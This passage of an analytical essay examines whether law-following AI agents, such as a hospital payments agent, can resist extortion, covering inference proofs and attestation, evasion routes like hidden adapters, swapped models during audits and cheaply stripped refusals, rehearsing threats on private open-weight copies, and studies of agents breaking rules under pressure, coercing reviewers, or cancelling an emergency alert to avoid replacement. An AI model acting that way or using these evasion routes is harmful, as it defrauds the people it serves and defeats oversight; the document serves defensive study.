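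The conversion changes the model a little. For Qwen2.5-32B, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at 86 per cent of positions. Two newer models lost less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, but their refusals may have changed more. The extortionist should therefore count refusals in the converted model, which he can do because the conversion program is public and always gives the same result.

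Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, works on a much larger model and keeps the weights hidden. The figures below come from Solberg and from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 32 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
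| Computing time, compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of a proof | 111 to 500 megabytes | 19 megabytes |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 19 to 56 seconds | 21 seconds |
| What a proof covers by default | The whole reply | One token |

Each developer used different software as the baseline, so the computing times are not strictly comparable, but both are far lower than what was possible a year earlier. *DiFR* (November 2025) cited a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that rate, a request of 1,024 tokens would take a month. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 221 to 226 seconds for a batch of 24 such requests, or a little over nine seconds each. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only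 earlier proof for the same 400-billion-parameter model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and takes about a minute and a half on one graphics processor. A hospital might not want to spend that on every message its agent reads, but it could easily afford to prove the few decisions that release large sums to new suppliers.

The last row of the table matters most to the bank. By default, FlashProve proves only that one token was the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. An altered agent could therefore write all but the last token of a payment instruction and have the original model supply that one. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. A proof from Sable covers the whole reply, but the checker must see the full text, including the hospital's instructions to its agent.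 The hospital could show this text to its bank, but it would be unlikely to send its invoices to an extortionist, who would have to rely on the bank's word that the proof was valid.

Mistakes in the software are another risk. Anthropic's team wrote a version of FlashProve's protocol in the proof checker Lean and proved that version secure. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the Lean version, the technical paper and the running code all match.

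Checking part of a computation is much faster than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to a record of its computation and then reveals only the values along one path through the network. Committing took about 6 milliseconds and checking the evidence about 12, whereas an older system took 388 seconds to produce a full proof for Llama 2 7B. The partial check gives the client less assurance than a full proof would.

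### What a match leaves open

Even if the bank has established that the hospital's agent runs exactly the published weights, the agent may still pay the false invoice, because its behaviour also depends on the text it receives and the software around it.

The director could add a line to the agent's standing instructions saying that the scanners arrived on Tuesday and the finance office has inspected them. The bill would then look ordinary to the agent. Comparing answers is a poor way to detect this, because *API-TAIL* is designed to tolerate standing instructions, which honest providers often add. A proof from Sable exposes a hidden instruction, because it is valid only for the complete text that the model read.

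Technicians can also leave the published file unchanged and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software combines with the original ones as the model runs. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter instead of a new copy of the model. If the hardware attests only to the original file, its attestation remains true even when an adapter removes the agent's refusals. A proof of the full computation would fail, because the adapter changes that computation.

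Even a full proof does not cover the agent's tools. The agent might look up each delivery in the hospital's stock records. If a technician enters 40 scanners that never arrived, a valid proof will show that the published model read the entry and approved the payment. A technician could also rewrite the software that passes the agent's decisions to the bank, so that it repeats the request until the agent agrees or sends the payment without consulting the agent.

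The bank would therefore need evidence about all of these:

- the original weights and any adapters
- the standing instructions and the settings for choosing words
- the code of each tool
- the program that sends instructions to the bank.

Attestation suits this better than proofs of the model's computation, since hardware can measure any program. *EnclaveX* (2026) extends attestation from the machine and its graphics processor to the application, and the whole process takes about 1.2 seconds. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to extend proofs to the numerical precision, the hidden instructions and the amount of reasoning behind a reply. His early results are on small models, and one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Neither attestation nor proofs can establish that the scanners are in the building. The bank would need a delivery record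 signed by someone the hospital doesn't control, such as the courier.

The hospital could also pass a check and then switch models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* raises the possibility that a provider might run a clean model only while under audit. Suppose the technicians need the altered copy for ten minutes, and the bank checks at random moments, once an hour on average. The chance that a check falls within those ten minutes is

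1 − *e*^(−10/60) ≈ 0.15.

If the bank checked every minute on average, it would almost certainly notice, but the money might already be gone. It would do better to demand evidence with each payment. The bank could send a new random number each time and require the hardware to include it in the signed statement, so that the hospital couldn't reuse an old statement. Each attestation takes just over a second, so this would hardly delay payments.

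Alternatively, the hardware could hold the key that authorises payments and release it only to software with the right measurement. A replacement agent could not then sign an instruction. The hospital would need a new attestation after every restart, and the bank would need to approve a new measurement after any change to the weights, instructions or tools.

Evidence of this kind works for payments because the bank can reject an instruction that arrives without it. Solberg points out that no proof can prevent a provider from declining to answer. But the extortionist gets nothing from an agent that stays silent, so the bank needs to check only the payments. If the bank announces this rule, the extortionist can learn of it before he chooses whom to threaten.

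### Agent IDs and certified chips

Tying an agent to published weights is useful to the bank only if somebody has tested how those weights respond to illegal orders. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using "agent IDs" to certify that an agent has met a minimum standard on tests of law-following. They imagine government agents that refuse to deal with any agent that cannot show it follows the law. The bank could apply the same rule to the agents that send it payments.

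Such an ID could be a tester's signed statement that the system with a certain hash achieved a certain score. An ID is only a file, so an altered agent could present the original agent's ID. The bank would also need an attestation that the system with that hash had sent the instruction. The signatures would then link the test score to the payment.

An ID would be only as informative as the tests behind it. Open-weight models did so badly in the Aithos tests that an accurate ID for one of them would encourage the extortionist. Any fine-tuning would also change the hash, so a hospital that trained its agent on old invoices would need a new ID. If the ID also covered instructions and tools, a change to either would invalidate it. Hernandez Delgado wants new tests after such changes anyway. The cost might persuade many hospitals to use a supplier's standard agent unmodified.

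O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that Congress could make any official act by an AI agent void unless somebody had shown, before the agent was deployed, that it followed the law. A court would then need to know, perhaps years later, which agent had acted. Proofs would help because they can still be checked long after the machine is gone. If the prison's AI warden had to store a proof with each order it gave, the prisoner's lawyer could check whether the approved model had written the order to withhold the prisoner's medicine. The lawyer would still have to find out whether someone had given the model false information.

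An ID gives others a reason to refuse to deal with an altered agent, but it does not stop anyone from running one. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore also consider chips that would run only agents that a public or private body had certified as law-following. They compare this to the iPhone, whose hardware helps Apple control which apps people can install, and suggest that Congress could require the government to run its agents only on such chips. The chip might hash the weights before loading them and check for the certifier's signature on the hash. Constantin describes a weaker arrangement, in which regulators could detect violations but not prevent them. They would use proofs like FlashProve's to check that a provider's chips were serving approved models.

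The rule that such a chip enforces would be difficult to write. The same weights can answer a student's questions or run a payments agent, depending on the ordinary software around them, and a chip that multiplies numbers cannot easily distinguish the two uses. A chip that rejected all uncertified weights would also stop the hospital from fine-tuning its agent for legitimate purposes. An owner with physical access to the chip could try to tamper with it, just as he could with the hardware behind an attestation.

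Older chips would also remain in use. A government department might have to buy certified chips and switch off the rest, but a payments agent can run on a modest graphics processor that the hospital already owns. The hospital's technicians could put an altered copy on that machine, and the payment would go through unless the bank required an ID and a fresh attestation.

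## Coercers who cannot change the running agent

Only someone with access to the hospital's machines can install an altered copy. An extortionist who has no such access, and cannot coerce anyone who does, can only write to the agent and hope that it pays. Published weights should deter him more than any other coercer, because he cannot change the hospital's agent by altering his own copy.

On the figures used so far, the coercer's threat is worth making only if the agent gives in more than 2 per cent of the time. If the weights are public, a few hundred refusals from his own copy would indicate that the rate is lower than that. This is better evidence than the hospital's assurance, since a hospital with a weak agent would give the same assurance. But he can also use the copy to search for a message that makes the agent give in.

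### Rehearsing on a private copy

The extortionist can test thousands of messages on a private copy unobserved and send only the most successful. Bengio and colleagues point out that flaws are harder to find in closed models because their providers control and monitor access.

Suppose that one wording of a threat in ten makes the agent pay a million dollars 10 per cent of the time, and that the other nine never work. A coercer who picks a wording at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time and gets 10,000 dollars on average. The threat costs 20,000 dollars to make, so he doesn't make it. If he has rehearsed on his own copy of the model, he can choose a wording that works 10 per cent of the time. That brings in 100,000 dollars on average, or 80,000 after the cost of the threat. The agent responds to each wording the same way in both cases, but rehearsal has shown the coercer which wordings can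 work.

Let *q*₁, *q*₂, … *q*ₘ be the success rates of *m* possible messages. An ordinary test estimates their average,

(*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₘ) / *m*,

but an extortionist with a copy acts on the highest of them,

max(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₘ).

To deter the coercer, the agent must keep its highest compliance rate below 2 per cent. A developer who reports an average of 1 per cent has not shown this, because the highest rate could still be 2 per cent or more.

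The extortionist has to allow for luck when he searches for a message that works. Suppose he tries 500 wordings 20 times each, and each wording really has a 1 per cent chance of success. About eight will still succeed twice or more, and so appear to work at least 10 per cent of the time. He can run those eight another 300 times each. A message that really works 10 per cent of the time would then succeed about 30 times, and one that was only lucky about three times. The whole search takes 12,400 runs, or 124 dollars if each costs a cent. If no message survives the second round, he has a much better reason to give up than a random test could have given him, because he was looking for the agent's weakest point. Rehearsal therefore makes a very firm agent's refusal more credible, but it can also reveal which messages work on an agent that is firm only on average.

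A message that works on the coercer's copy may still fail on the hospital's agent, which has its own standing instructions and perhaps extra training on old invoices. Suppose the message succeeds 10 per cent of the time if the copy closely resembles the hospital's agent, and 1 per cent of the time if it doesn't. The threat is then worth making if the chance of a close resemblance is above one in nine. The hospital can reduce that chance by keeping its instructions secret, but it would have to reduce it a long way to make the threat not worth making.

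Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so rehearsal can also harm hospitals that never chose an open model. Once the provider of a closed model learns of a message that works, it can at least correct the model for every customer at once. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version but can't make hospitals install it.

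### Agents under social pressure

The gap between an agent's worst-case and average behaviour depends on how much its behaviour changes with what it reads. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found very large changes. They tested twelve models, ten of them open-weight, as a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system, where an employee asked for a supplier of printer toner. The assistant's instructions included a state regulation about buying from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged 5,200 dollars and the cheapest uncertified one 2,800, so obeying the regulation cost the company an extra 2,400 dollars.

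When the instructions stated the regulation as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models obeyed it every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was 2,400 dollars, compliance fell from 100 per cent to 34 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 for Google's open-weight Gemma 4. When the audit became likely and the fine rose to 7,200 dollars, Gemini again obeyed every time. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had found a similar effect in people. When daycare centres began to fine parents for late pick-ups, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price.

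Stating a penalty can therefore lead a model to weigh the costs and benefits of obeying a law instead of treating it as a duty. Five of the twelve models obeyed every time despite the small fine, so only some models have this weakness. But a model that has it behaves like the henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, and a threat can change the consequences of obeying or breaking the law. If a saving of 2,400 dollars can outweigh the law, the prospect of a five-million-dollar leak might do so more easily.

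Okamoto and colleagues also had employees try nine kinds of pressure, such as claiming a manager's permission, playing down the risk or pleading a deadline. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS withstood them fairly well on average, obeying the regulation 72 per cent of the time when the fine was small or the instructions mentioned none. Its worst result was 9 per cent, when the instructions described the regulation in neutral terms and mentioned the small fine, and the employee pleaded a deadline. No other model did better in that case, and ten of the twelve never obeyed. An extortionist with a copy of the model could try thousands of tactics rather than the nine that exposed this weakness.

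The researchers then told the agents to follow all applicable laws whatever a user requested. Under the same deadline, this brought Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100 per cent, but GPT-OSS reached only 45 per cent and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at zero. An extortionist who rehearses without knowing whether the hospital's instructions include such a sentence could therefore badly misjudge his chances with some models, but hardly at all with others.

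Two of the results could help the hospital. Agents that had broken the rule often corrected themselves when an employee asked them to double-check their answer, while agents that had obeyed it mostly stood by their choice. In 96 per cent of more than 6,700 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning. The hospital's software could therefore ask the agent to double-check every payment to a new supplier, and a second program could read the agent's reasons before the payment is sent. An extortionist who knew about these checks could include them in his rehearsals.

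An environmental rule about toner is a much weaker test of an agent's character than fraud, and the pressure came from an employee the agent was there to help. A stranger demanding a false payment would probably succeed less often than these employees did, unless he posed as one of them. The figures for a single combination of conditions, such as GPT-OSS's 9 per cent, also rest on at most 25 runs each.

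Pretending to be somebody important seems to work especially well. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MAC-Bench, a benchmark that turns laws and security standards into 847 rules that a program can check. It places agents in simulated workplaces with databases and files, gives them a task that is easier to finish by breaking a rule, and checks every step they take. When the requests were neutral, six models scored between 94 and 99 per cent for compliance with the rules. The researchers then added one kind of pressure at a time.

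| Pressure | Average fall in compliance, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A request from a senior executive | 48.8 |
| Vague instructions | 38.4 |
| A tight deadline | 34.7 |
| A personal appeal | 28.8 |

DeepSeek-V3's score fell furthest when an executive made the request, from 95.3 to 30.1 per cent, while Claude 3.5's fell from 99.2 to 78.5 per cent. When the researchers combined an executive's authority with a deadline, five models scored between 12 and 40 per cent on financial rules.

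Those last figures probably make the hospital's position look worse than it is. The score weights violations by their seriousness, so a score of 12 per cent does not mean that the agent stayed within the law in 12 per cent of runs. The agents also worked in teams, where each could concentrate on its own part and leave the rules to the others. Under the same pressure, GPT-4o scored 38.5 per cent in such a team and 72.1 per cent alone. Several of the models were already old when the benchmark appeared in June 2026. Even so, scores fell so far from nearly perfect that a high score on neutral requests is a poor guide to how an agent will respond to an extortionist.

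### Threats against the agent or other people

None of the tests of social pressure included a threat to hurt someone unless the agent broke the law. Few experiments have used real threats, and most of those lack some element of extortion.

Fortune (2025) reported an early example in which Anthropic gave models a goal that conflicted with a company executive's plans and told them they faced replacement. Most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die. Anthropic called the scenario "extremely contrived". It also differs from extortion because nobody offered to call off the replacement in return for an illegal act. The models acted against the source of the threat, which is close to the opposite of giving in to it.

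In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested whether threats made models answer difficult academic questions more accurately. The threats made no meaningful difference on average, but changing the prompt could dramatically affect accuracy on individual questions, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit. The experiment didn't test whether threats make models break the law. But if threats affect obedience in the same way, a few messages could work very well even if the average effect is close to zero. An extortionist could find those messages only by trying them, which is easy with a private copy of the model.

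*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) came closer by tempting agents to break rules under growing pressure. Each of twelve models had a task and two tools for completing it. The permitted tool always returned an error. The other tool worked, but the instructions forbade it and described the harm it would do. If an agent did not use the forbidden tool, the researchers sent up to twelve messages, each more forceful than the last. In one version, the messages threatened the agent with replacement or the loss of its functions. In other versions, they dealt with money, deadlines, scarce resources, the promise of power or a lack of oversight.

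On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 per cent of runs without pressure and 46.9 per cent by the end of the messages. The rate rose from 2.2 to 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 37.1 to 79.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All six kinds of pressure, including threats against the agent, raised the rate, and threats were not unusually effective. The models knew the rule, since they almost always answered correctly when the researchers asked whether they could use the tool.

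A run counted as a failure if the agent used the forbidden tool even once, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to the chance that any single message succeeds. That makes them more useful here, because an extortionist who keeps writing also needs only one success. The test also resembles extortion in that the broken tool left the agent with no permitted way to end the pressure. But the messages came from automatic systems and managers inside the agent's own organisation, and an agent has more reason to listen to them than to a criminal.

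The closest experiment to the hospital's case is in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, November 2026), where one agent tried to get a proposal past a reviewing agent that was supposed to reject it. The reviewers checked a company's plans against European data protection law, looked for security flaws in software, or compared a scientific report with the plan its authors had registered. In the coercion runs, the first agent could cause harm and threaten more. In the data protection case, for example, it could file a complaint about the reviewer's performance or report a named employee to the personnel department.

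Coercion had no effect on the data protection reviewers. In the other two reviews, it raised approvals by about 30 percentage points in the runs where the first agent used it. Across all the runs where the researchers told the first agent to coerce, the increases were smaller, at about 14 and 9 points, largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce anyone in 95 per cent of its runs.

The threats themselves probably account for only part of these increases. The first agent could continue after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended with the reviewer's first decision, so coercion runs gave the reviewer more chances to approve. Threats also nearly always came with arguments, and 42 per cent of the coercion runs contained a false claim. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever threatened and won approval in 18 per cent of its runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in every run and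 won approval in 13 and 12 per cent. When reviewers rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80 per cent of the time and said 77 per cent of the time that it had no bearing on their decision. They never gave a threat as their reason for approving, but threats may still have influenced them, since a model's stated reasons may be incomplete.

Across the three reviews, telling the first agent to deceive raised approvals by 31 points, compared with 6 for telling it to coerce. An extortionist who searches for the most effective message may therefore end up with one that contains no threat, such as a forged delivery note with a polite request for payment. An agent's firmness against threats gives him no reason to drop that plan. The hospital also needs a low *q* for lies, and lying may take less effort than extortion because the liar doesn't have to steal patient records first.

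These results come from three reviewing models, only one of which, Gemma 4, has open weights. The threatened harm was mild compared with publishing thousands of medical records. Smith and colleagues know of no earlier study that isolates coercion between AI agents. Nobody seems to have tested what a payments agent does when a criminal threatens innocent people and demands money, so the numbers for *q* in the hospital's case are guesses.

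### Deflecting threats

An agent can also limit the harm from threats without refusing them all. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless his AI agent withdraws from the local market. Bob could give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from anything he values. If that goal is to stop Alice from burning 100 dollars, and the agent gives it the same weight as stopping the advertisements, she can threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to work as the original, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, Bob's business is unharmed.

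The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a harmless substitute that would be equally burdensome for the threatener, and tested whether models responded to both in the same way. Instructions alone worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a program that prompts the model in three separate conversations. The model first checks whether the message contains a substitute threat, then translates it into the ordinary one, and then responds to the translation. This program also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

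A surrogate goal doesn't suit a demand for a false payment, because it leaves the agent as willing to give in as before, and a law-following agent shouldn't be willing at all. It could help with threats that demand something lawful, such as leaving a market. Like a refusal, it works only if the threatener believes in it. Published weights would let Alice check a fine-tuned agent by sending her copy both kinds of threat. She would learn much less from them about an agent that relies on the three-step program, which is ordinary software outside the weights.

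### Wanting an ability or a position

An extortionist threatens an agent because it can do something for him that he can't easily get elsewhere. Published weights can remove that reason. If he wants a forged delivery note, any capable model can write it, and he can remove the refusals from his own copy for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. The gain *B* from coercing somebody else's agent is then no more than the price of altering a copy. If the threat costs 20,000 dollars, he would not make it even if the agent were certain to obey. The agent's refusal is no less credible, but it no longer prevents the forgery.

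A copy has the original's abilities but not its access or standing. The hospital's agent can draw on a particular account, holds the key that signs instructions to the bank, and sends messages that staff act on because of where they come from. None of this is in the weights, so a coercer who needs it still has to get past the original agent or find another way into the hospital.

Some frauds require only documents, while others also require a particular agent to act. Someone who sells shares in an imaginary company to pensioners needs persuasive letters and a false prospectus, and an altered copy can write both. The false invoice for scanners also requires the hospital's own agent to pay it. Publication of the weights helps this criminal in two ways, since an altered copy can write the invoice and the delivery note, and an unaltered one can show him whether they are likely to succeed. The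 refusal of the hospital's agent matters only at the last step, but he gets none of the two million dollars unless that agent pays.

An illegal bank transfer depends almost entirely on position. The extortionist's copy can write a payment instruction identical to the hospital's, but the bank will reject it because it lacks the right signature. If an altered model is good enough at hacking to steal the signing key, however, its ability gives him that position, and he can pay himself without persuading the agent. Against such a model, the agent's refusal protects the money only if the key is secure or the bank also requires fresh evidence of which agent is sending the instruction.

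A copy of a government agent can likewise draft an unlawful order but has no authority to issue it. Suppose a gang wants one of its members released from a prison run by an AI warden, and threatens to bomb a courthouse unless the warden signs a release. A copy of the warden's model on a laptop could draft a flawless release order, but the guards would not open the gate for it. The gang needs the real warden's authority, so the real warden's refusal matters as much as a human warden's would.

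In the invented case of the president who has a rival killed, the military agents hack a self-driving bus. The attack doesn't depend on their rank, so anyone with an altered model of similar skill could attempt it. The official agents' refusal therefore protects the rival only if they have something that a copy lacks, such as secret intelligence about the bus's route. Whether a refusal can prevent unlawful surveillance depends on who holds the records. An outsider who wants to search a tax office's files needs the office's agent or a way to break in, but an official who already has the files can give them to any model that will search them.

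The hospital can also limit its agent's position, for example by requiring a second approval before the agent pays a new supplier more than 400,000 dollars. If the extortionist again keeps half, *B* falls from one million dollars to 200,000. His best rehearsed message, with its 10 per cent chance of success, then brings in an average of 20,000 dollars, which only covers the cost of the threat. With a limit of 100,000 dollars, he would need a message that worked 40 per cent of the time to break even.

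## Owners, people who threaten owners, and governments

### An owner who wants the crime

A payment limit holds back an extortionist who can only write to the hospital's agent, but the hospital's director can raise the limit. Suppose the director, whom nobody is threatening, has registered a company in his cousin's name and wants the hospital to pay it 400,000 dollars for scanners that don't exist. The agent refuses, as the published model did in thousands of tests. An extortionist would then have to find an easier target, but the director can change the agent.

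He goes ahead if his gain, *G*, is larger than the price of removing the refusal plus the expected legal cost:

*G* > *k* + *L*.

For a payments agent, *k* is at most about 2,000 dollars, so the refusal costs him at most about 0.5 per cent of the 400,000 dollars he hopes to steal. That loss will not deter someone who is willing to risk prison for the full amount.

A dishonest owner who can't remove the agent's refusal himself has to ask a technician, who may say no or go to the police. Suppose a conviction would be as bad for him as losing two million dollars, and he thinks there is a one in ten chance that the technician will report him. Asking then adds 200,000 dollars to *L*, a hundred times the technician's bill. The refusal therefore restrains him, if at all, mainly by making him involve another person.

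A hospital that pays its suppliers through clerks already has this safeguard, because the director would have to ask one of them to make the payment. Replacing the clerks with an AI henchman would remove it. A law-following agent would partly restore it, because the director would have to ask technical staff to remove the agent's refusals.

The director can make that conversation less awkward by lying. He might complain that the agent keeps rejecting good invoices and ask for a version that refuses less often. Complaints like this are often true. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic helped fix the problem, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*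 (2026). A technician who has dealt with a few such complaints would not find the director's request odd.

He might also manage without a technician, since he can rent a model that doesn't refuse. Someone who knows the hospital's payment system still has to connect the model to it, but in a small clinic that person may be the owner.

The time it takes to remove an agent's refusals hardly matters to an embezzler, who can wait until next week. It matters more when the owner has a deadline. If safety inspectors arrive at nine tomorrow and the director wants the agent to backdate the maintenance records tonight, a removal that takes technicians two days will come too late. But the delay stops only owners who haven't prepared, since one who expects to make such requests can keep an altered copy of the model ready.

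A supplier or a patient therefore learns little about the director from a published model that always refuses. Publication may even make him harder to catch. Tse and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer see how people use the model or trace a particular misuse to its source. The provider of a rented model, however, may have records that the police can request, which raises *L* even if the provider never looks at them.

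### Threats to an owner

An honest director may also break the law if someone frightens him enough. Suppose publishing the patient records would cost the hospital 2.2 million dollars and the extortionist wants two million, so *H* is 200,000 dollars. Removing the agent's refusal costs 500 dollars. If the expected legal cost of the false payment is 50,000 dollars, the director gives in, because *H* is more than the combined cost of 50,500 dollars, but he refuses if the expected legal cost is 300,000 dollars.

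Making removal free would not change his decision in either case. With these figures, *k* changes his decision only if *L* is between 199,500 and 200,000 dollars.

The extortionist doesn't know what *L* is for any particular director. Suppose he thinks it equally likely to be any sum from zero to 400,000 dollars. The chance that a director gives in is then

(*H* − *k*) / 400,000,

or 49.9 per cent when *k* is 500 dollars. Raising *k* to 50,000 dollars, the top estimate for one of the largest models, brings the chance down to 37.5 per cent. The extortionist still needs a chance of only 2 per cent. For him to stay away, *k* would have to be more than 192,000 dollars.

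Adding 192,000 dollars to every director's *L* would have the same effect, because the owner's condition depends only on the sum of *L* and the cost of removal. Nobody knows how to make refusals that expensive to remove from a published payments agent, so while removal is this cheap, protection has to come mainly from the law. A legislature can raise the penalty, and the police can catch more offenders.

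How well it does so depends partly on who suffers. The leak hurts the hospital, but the director might go to prison for paying, so he may refuse even when paying would be cheaper for the hospital. If the only penalty is a fine that the hospital pays, he has less reason to refuse. He should also consider the risk of a second demand, because paying a false invoice gives the extortionist proof of a crime to threaten him with.

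An extortionist who understands this will threaten the director himself. A threat to kill his child raises *H* above any sum in these examples. It also lowers *L*, because common-law courts generally excuse crimes other than murder committed under an immediate threat of death or serious injury, though not under a threat to publish records. The law therefore gives the hospital the least protection against the most violent coercers, but it would be cruel to punish people who give in to such threats. The hospital needs a safeguard against these coercers that the director can't undo in time, such as the bank's 48-hour delay for new suppliers.

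### Renting a closed model

If the hospital rents a closed model instead, the director can't alter it without the provider's help, so he has to persuade or deceive the provider, or replace the model.

Persuading the provider is unlikely to work, because it loses nothing if the hospital's patient records appear online and would lose a great deal if other customers learned that it removes safeguards on request. By agreeing, it would also take part in a fraud. The extortionist could threaten the provider too, but he would need some leverage over it. Deceiving the provider is easier, because honest customers also ask for fewer refusals, and the provider has to tell their requests from the director's.

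The weakness is that the hospital may be able to replace the agent. If it can switch to an altered open model for about a thousand dollars, 49.8 per cent of directors in the example above would give in, instead of 49.9 per cent.

Renting the agent protects the hospital very little unless the bank accepts instructions only from that agent. If the bank does, the director is in the position of Schelling's truck driver. He can't make the payment however frightened he is, and he can prove this to the extortionist by showing the contract and the bank's rule. A hospital with an open model would be almost as safe if the bank demanded good evidence that the agent was unaltered. The difference is that the hospital owns the hardware that supplies this evidence, while the provider of a rented model keeps its hardware somewhere else.

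### What could raise the legal cost

Most of *L* comes from ordinary criminal law, under which a false payment is a crime whether a clerk or an agent makes it. Rules aimed at the altered model could add to *L*, but few of them affect the hospital.

| Rule | Who has to obey it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against fraud and false accounting | Everyone | In force |
| Sanctions for AI henchmen, suggested by O’Keefe and colleagues | People who develop, possess, deploy or use them | A proposal |
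| Model licences | Whoever uses the model | In force, though many set no limits on use |
| Hosting sites' rules | People who upload models | In force, with patchy enforcement |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers, and anyone who modifies a model on a very large scale | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that fines and civil liability could discourage people from developing, possessing, deploying and using henchmen. Prohibiting each of these would affect different people. A ban on development would apply to whoever removes a model's refusals and uploads the result. Bans on deployment and use would apply to the hospital during the ten minutes the altered copy is running. A ban on possession would apply to a director who keeps an altered copy on a spare disk, even before he has paid anybody, and investigators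 may still find the file long after the payment.

Any such sanction has to account for the chance that an offender isn't caught. If only one offender in ten is caught, the fine has to be 1.92 million dollars to add 192,000 dollars to *L*, but if half are caught, 384,000 dollars is enough. Having an outside auditor check the files on the hospital's machines every week could therefore deter as much as a fivefold increase in the fine, if it raised the share of offenders caught from a tenth to half.

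Defining the offence would be hard. A strict ban on possessing agents that don't follow the law would cover every open-weight model that Aithos tested. A ban on deliberately altered copies would be narrower, but it would need exemptions for researchers who remove refusals to study them, and for cases such as a hospital that accidentally weakened its agent's refusals while training it on old invoices.

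Licences do little to restrain owners. Alibaba published Qwen3 8B under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek published V3.2 under the MIT licence, and both licences let people modify the model for any purpose. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbids using the model to further fraud. A hospital that breaks it can lose the right to use the model, and Meta could sue. But Meta would first have to find out, and a director who is already risking prosecution for fraud is unlikely to be deterred by a breach of contract claim.

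Taking down an altered model slightly inconveniences the person who uploaded it, but a hosting site's rules on uploading don't apply to a hospital that downloads a copy. If the site gave the police a list of who had downloaded altered models, the hospital would be more likely to get caught, but its director could use another site.

The EU AI Act applies to some people who modify models. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a modifier as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Computing for training grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train it on about 670 billion more to pass the threshold, while removing its refusals might take a million tokens. Even above the threshold, the basic duties concern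 documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and do not require a model to refuse anything. Only providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce risks.

The Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Whoever substantially modifies one takes on its maker's duties. A program that pays suppliers is probably not on the high-risk list.

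A legislature can also raise *L* without mentioning AI. Since 2022 Florida has forbidden its state agencies, counties and municipalities to comply with ransom demands, much as the old English law forbade paying tribute to pirates. The ban applies however the victim pays, and it gives a law-following agent a clear rule. It also removes an easy alternative for the extortionist. Where paying a ransom openly is legal, he can demand an open payment, and an agent that refuses only illegal orders has no reason to object.

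### When the owner is a government

These rules all work through *L*, which may be close to zero for a government. The state is often immune from lawsuits. Its prosecutors may be reluctant to charge officials who carried out its policy, and in the United States the president can pardon them for federal crimes. If *L* is zero, the owner's condition becomes *G* > *k*, and even the highest estimate of *k*, $50,000, is negligible for a government.

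A government can alter an open model without asking anybody outside. It has the machines, it can hire the specialists, and under an Apache or MIT licence it needs no permission. The people it employs can still get in the way, but it needs far fewer of them. Suppose that a programme of unlawful surveillance takes 500 officials, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. If they act independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is

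0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 per cent.

If altered agents do the work and only five technicians know about the alteration, the chance is

0.99⁵ ≈ 95 per cent.

Real officials don't act independently, since one brave official may encourage others and a purge may silence many at once. But the gap is so wide that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. An agent with published weights and a trained refusal leaves the public relying on only five technicians instead of the 500 officials.

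A government that uses a closed model has to deal with its developer, which can say no in public. In 2026 one developer did.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law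 was not written to address.

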